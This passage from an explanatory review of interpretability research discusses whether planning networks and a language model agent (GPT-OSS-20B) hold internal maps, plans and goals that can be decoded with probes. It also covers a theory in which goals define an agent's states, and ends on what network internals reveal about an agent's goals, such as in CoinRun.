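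The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, where the first path to connect is usually the shortest, so behaviour in the training levels would hardly have revealed it. But it is direct evidence that a network can search for a plan without scoring plans by the reward used to train it.

The Sokoban network only partly fits Xu's definition of mechanism. It has a recognisable optimisation process, but its path channels combine the plan, the plan's value and some knowledge of how boxes move. The attraction of a target seems to be encoded in the connections that start paths there. Someone could replace PlaNet's reward model with another, but the Sokoban network has no obvious equivalent.

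### A language model with a blurred map

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map and a plan inside their language model agent, which sometimes picked up a useless key. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads a grid as text and reasons in words before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict each cell's contents from the model's activity just before it began to reason.

A small neural network identified about 70% of the cells correctly, and 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, the kind that worked in Sokoban, identified only 39.1% in those grids. The model's map was imprecise. Even in 15 by 15 grids, the neural network placed the agent and the target less than two steps from their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

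A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were correct on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the target using an inaccurate map.

This figure probably overstates the link between wrong moves and inaccurate maps, because the two can match by chance. In an open area, two of the four moves often bring an agent closer to a target. In the most maze-like grids, where only one move is right, the share was 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid somewhat better overall than the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some of the model's information about the grid.

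The probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while their accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The probes detected longer plans only weakly. Before reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The researchers then tried to change the moves by replacing the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the target was elsewhere. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model answered. In Sokoban, writing to the stored plan redirected the agent, but there is no comparable evidence that this decoded map guides the language model.

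Even a perfect map would not have identified the model's goal. The prompt gives the target's position, and a model trying to avoid the target would also have to represent that position. To find the goal inside the network, researchers would have to find what makes the model move towards the target.

### Can a model be separated from its goal?

These searches assume that a network's world model and its goal are separate. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that the two arise together. They draw on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued in about the seventh century that we group things by the purposes they serve. To a thirsty person, various objects are all "cups" because one can drink from them.

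The paper's example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. If you only want to reach the park, you can treat all six as equivalent. If you also want coffee on the way, you need to distinguish the routes that pass your café from those that don't.

Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal *g* ranks probability distributions over experiences, so it can compare policies with uncertain results. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state*, from the Greek word for "end" or "purpose", if the agent likes them equally well. The agent's states are then the groups that the goal creates:

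$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

Here Δ(*H*) is the set of all distributions over experiences, and ~<sub>*g*</sub> means "equally good for goal *g*". The agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences come closer, in KL divergence, to those in a state it prefers.

The influence can also go the other way, so that an agent's goal depends partly on what it can achieve. Early in a chess game, checkmate is too distant to guide a player with limited foresight, but developing the pieces is a usable aim. Amir and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds an intermediate state when a desired one is out of reach, and changes the goal to fit. The proposal is theoretical so far, and they call its predictions about the brain speculative.

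The traditional picture of an agent, with a world model separate from its goal, fits some of these agents better than others. MuZero's hidden states can leave out whatever doesn't matter to its task, and the Sokoban network represents values and movements in the same channels. DreamerV3 is closer to the traditional picture because it has a separate reward model.

The proposal by Amir and colleagues still separates the goal from the world model. They assume that the agent already has a fixed model of how its environment responds to actions, and they set aside how it learned this model. The goal determines which experiences count as the same, but not facts about the environment, such as whether a particular street leads to the park.

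The split also becomes clearer as an agent takes on more goals. A walker who sometimes wants coffee, sometimes shade and sometimes the fastest route has to keep track of what matters for each. With enough goals, the walker needs something close to an ordinary map, as we would expect from the theorem about general agents. An agent with a single goal, like the Othello player with its button, can manage with a much cruder model.

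Distinctions missing from a network can therefore be evidence about the agent's goals. If a CoinRun agent's internal states are the same whether the coin is beside the wall or halfway along the level, the agent can't be pursuing the coin rather than the wall. But finding the coin represented in the network doesn't show that the agent is pursuing it, because an agent trained to reconstruct the image may represent the coin and still run past it.
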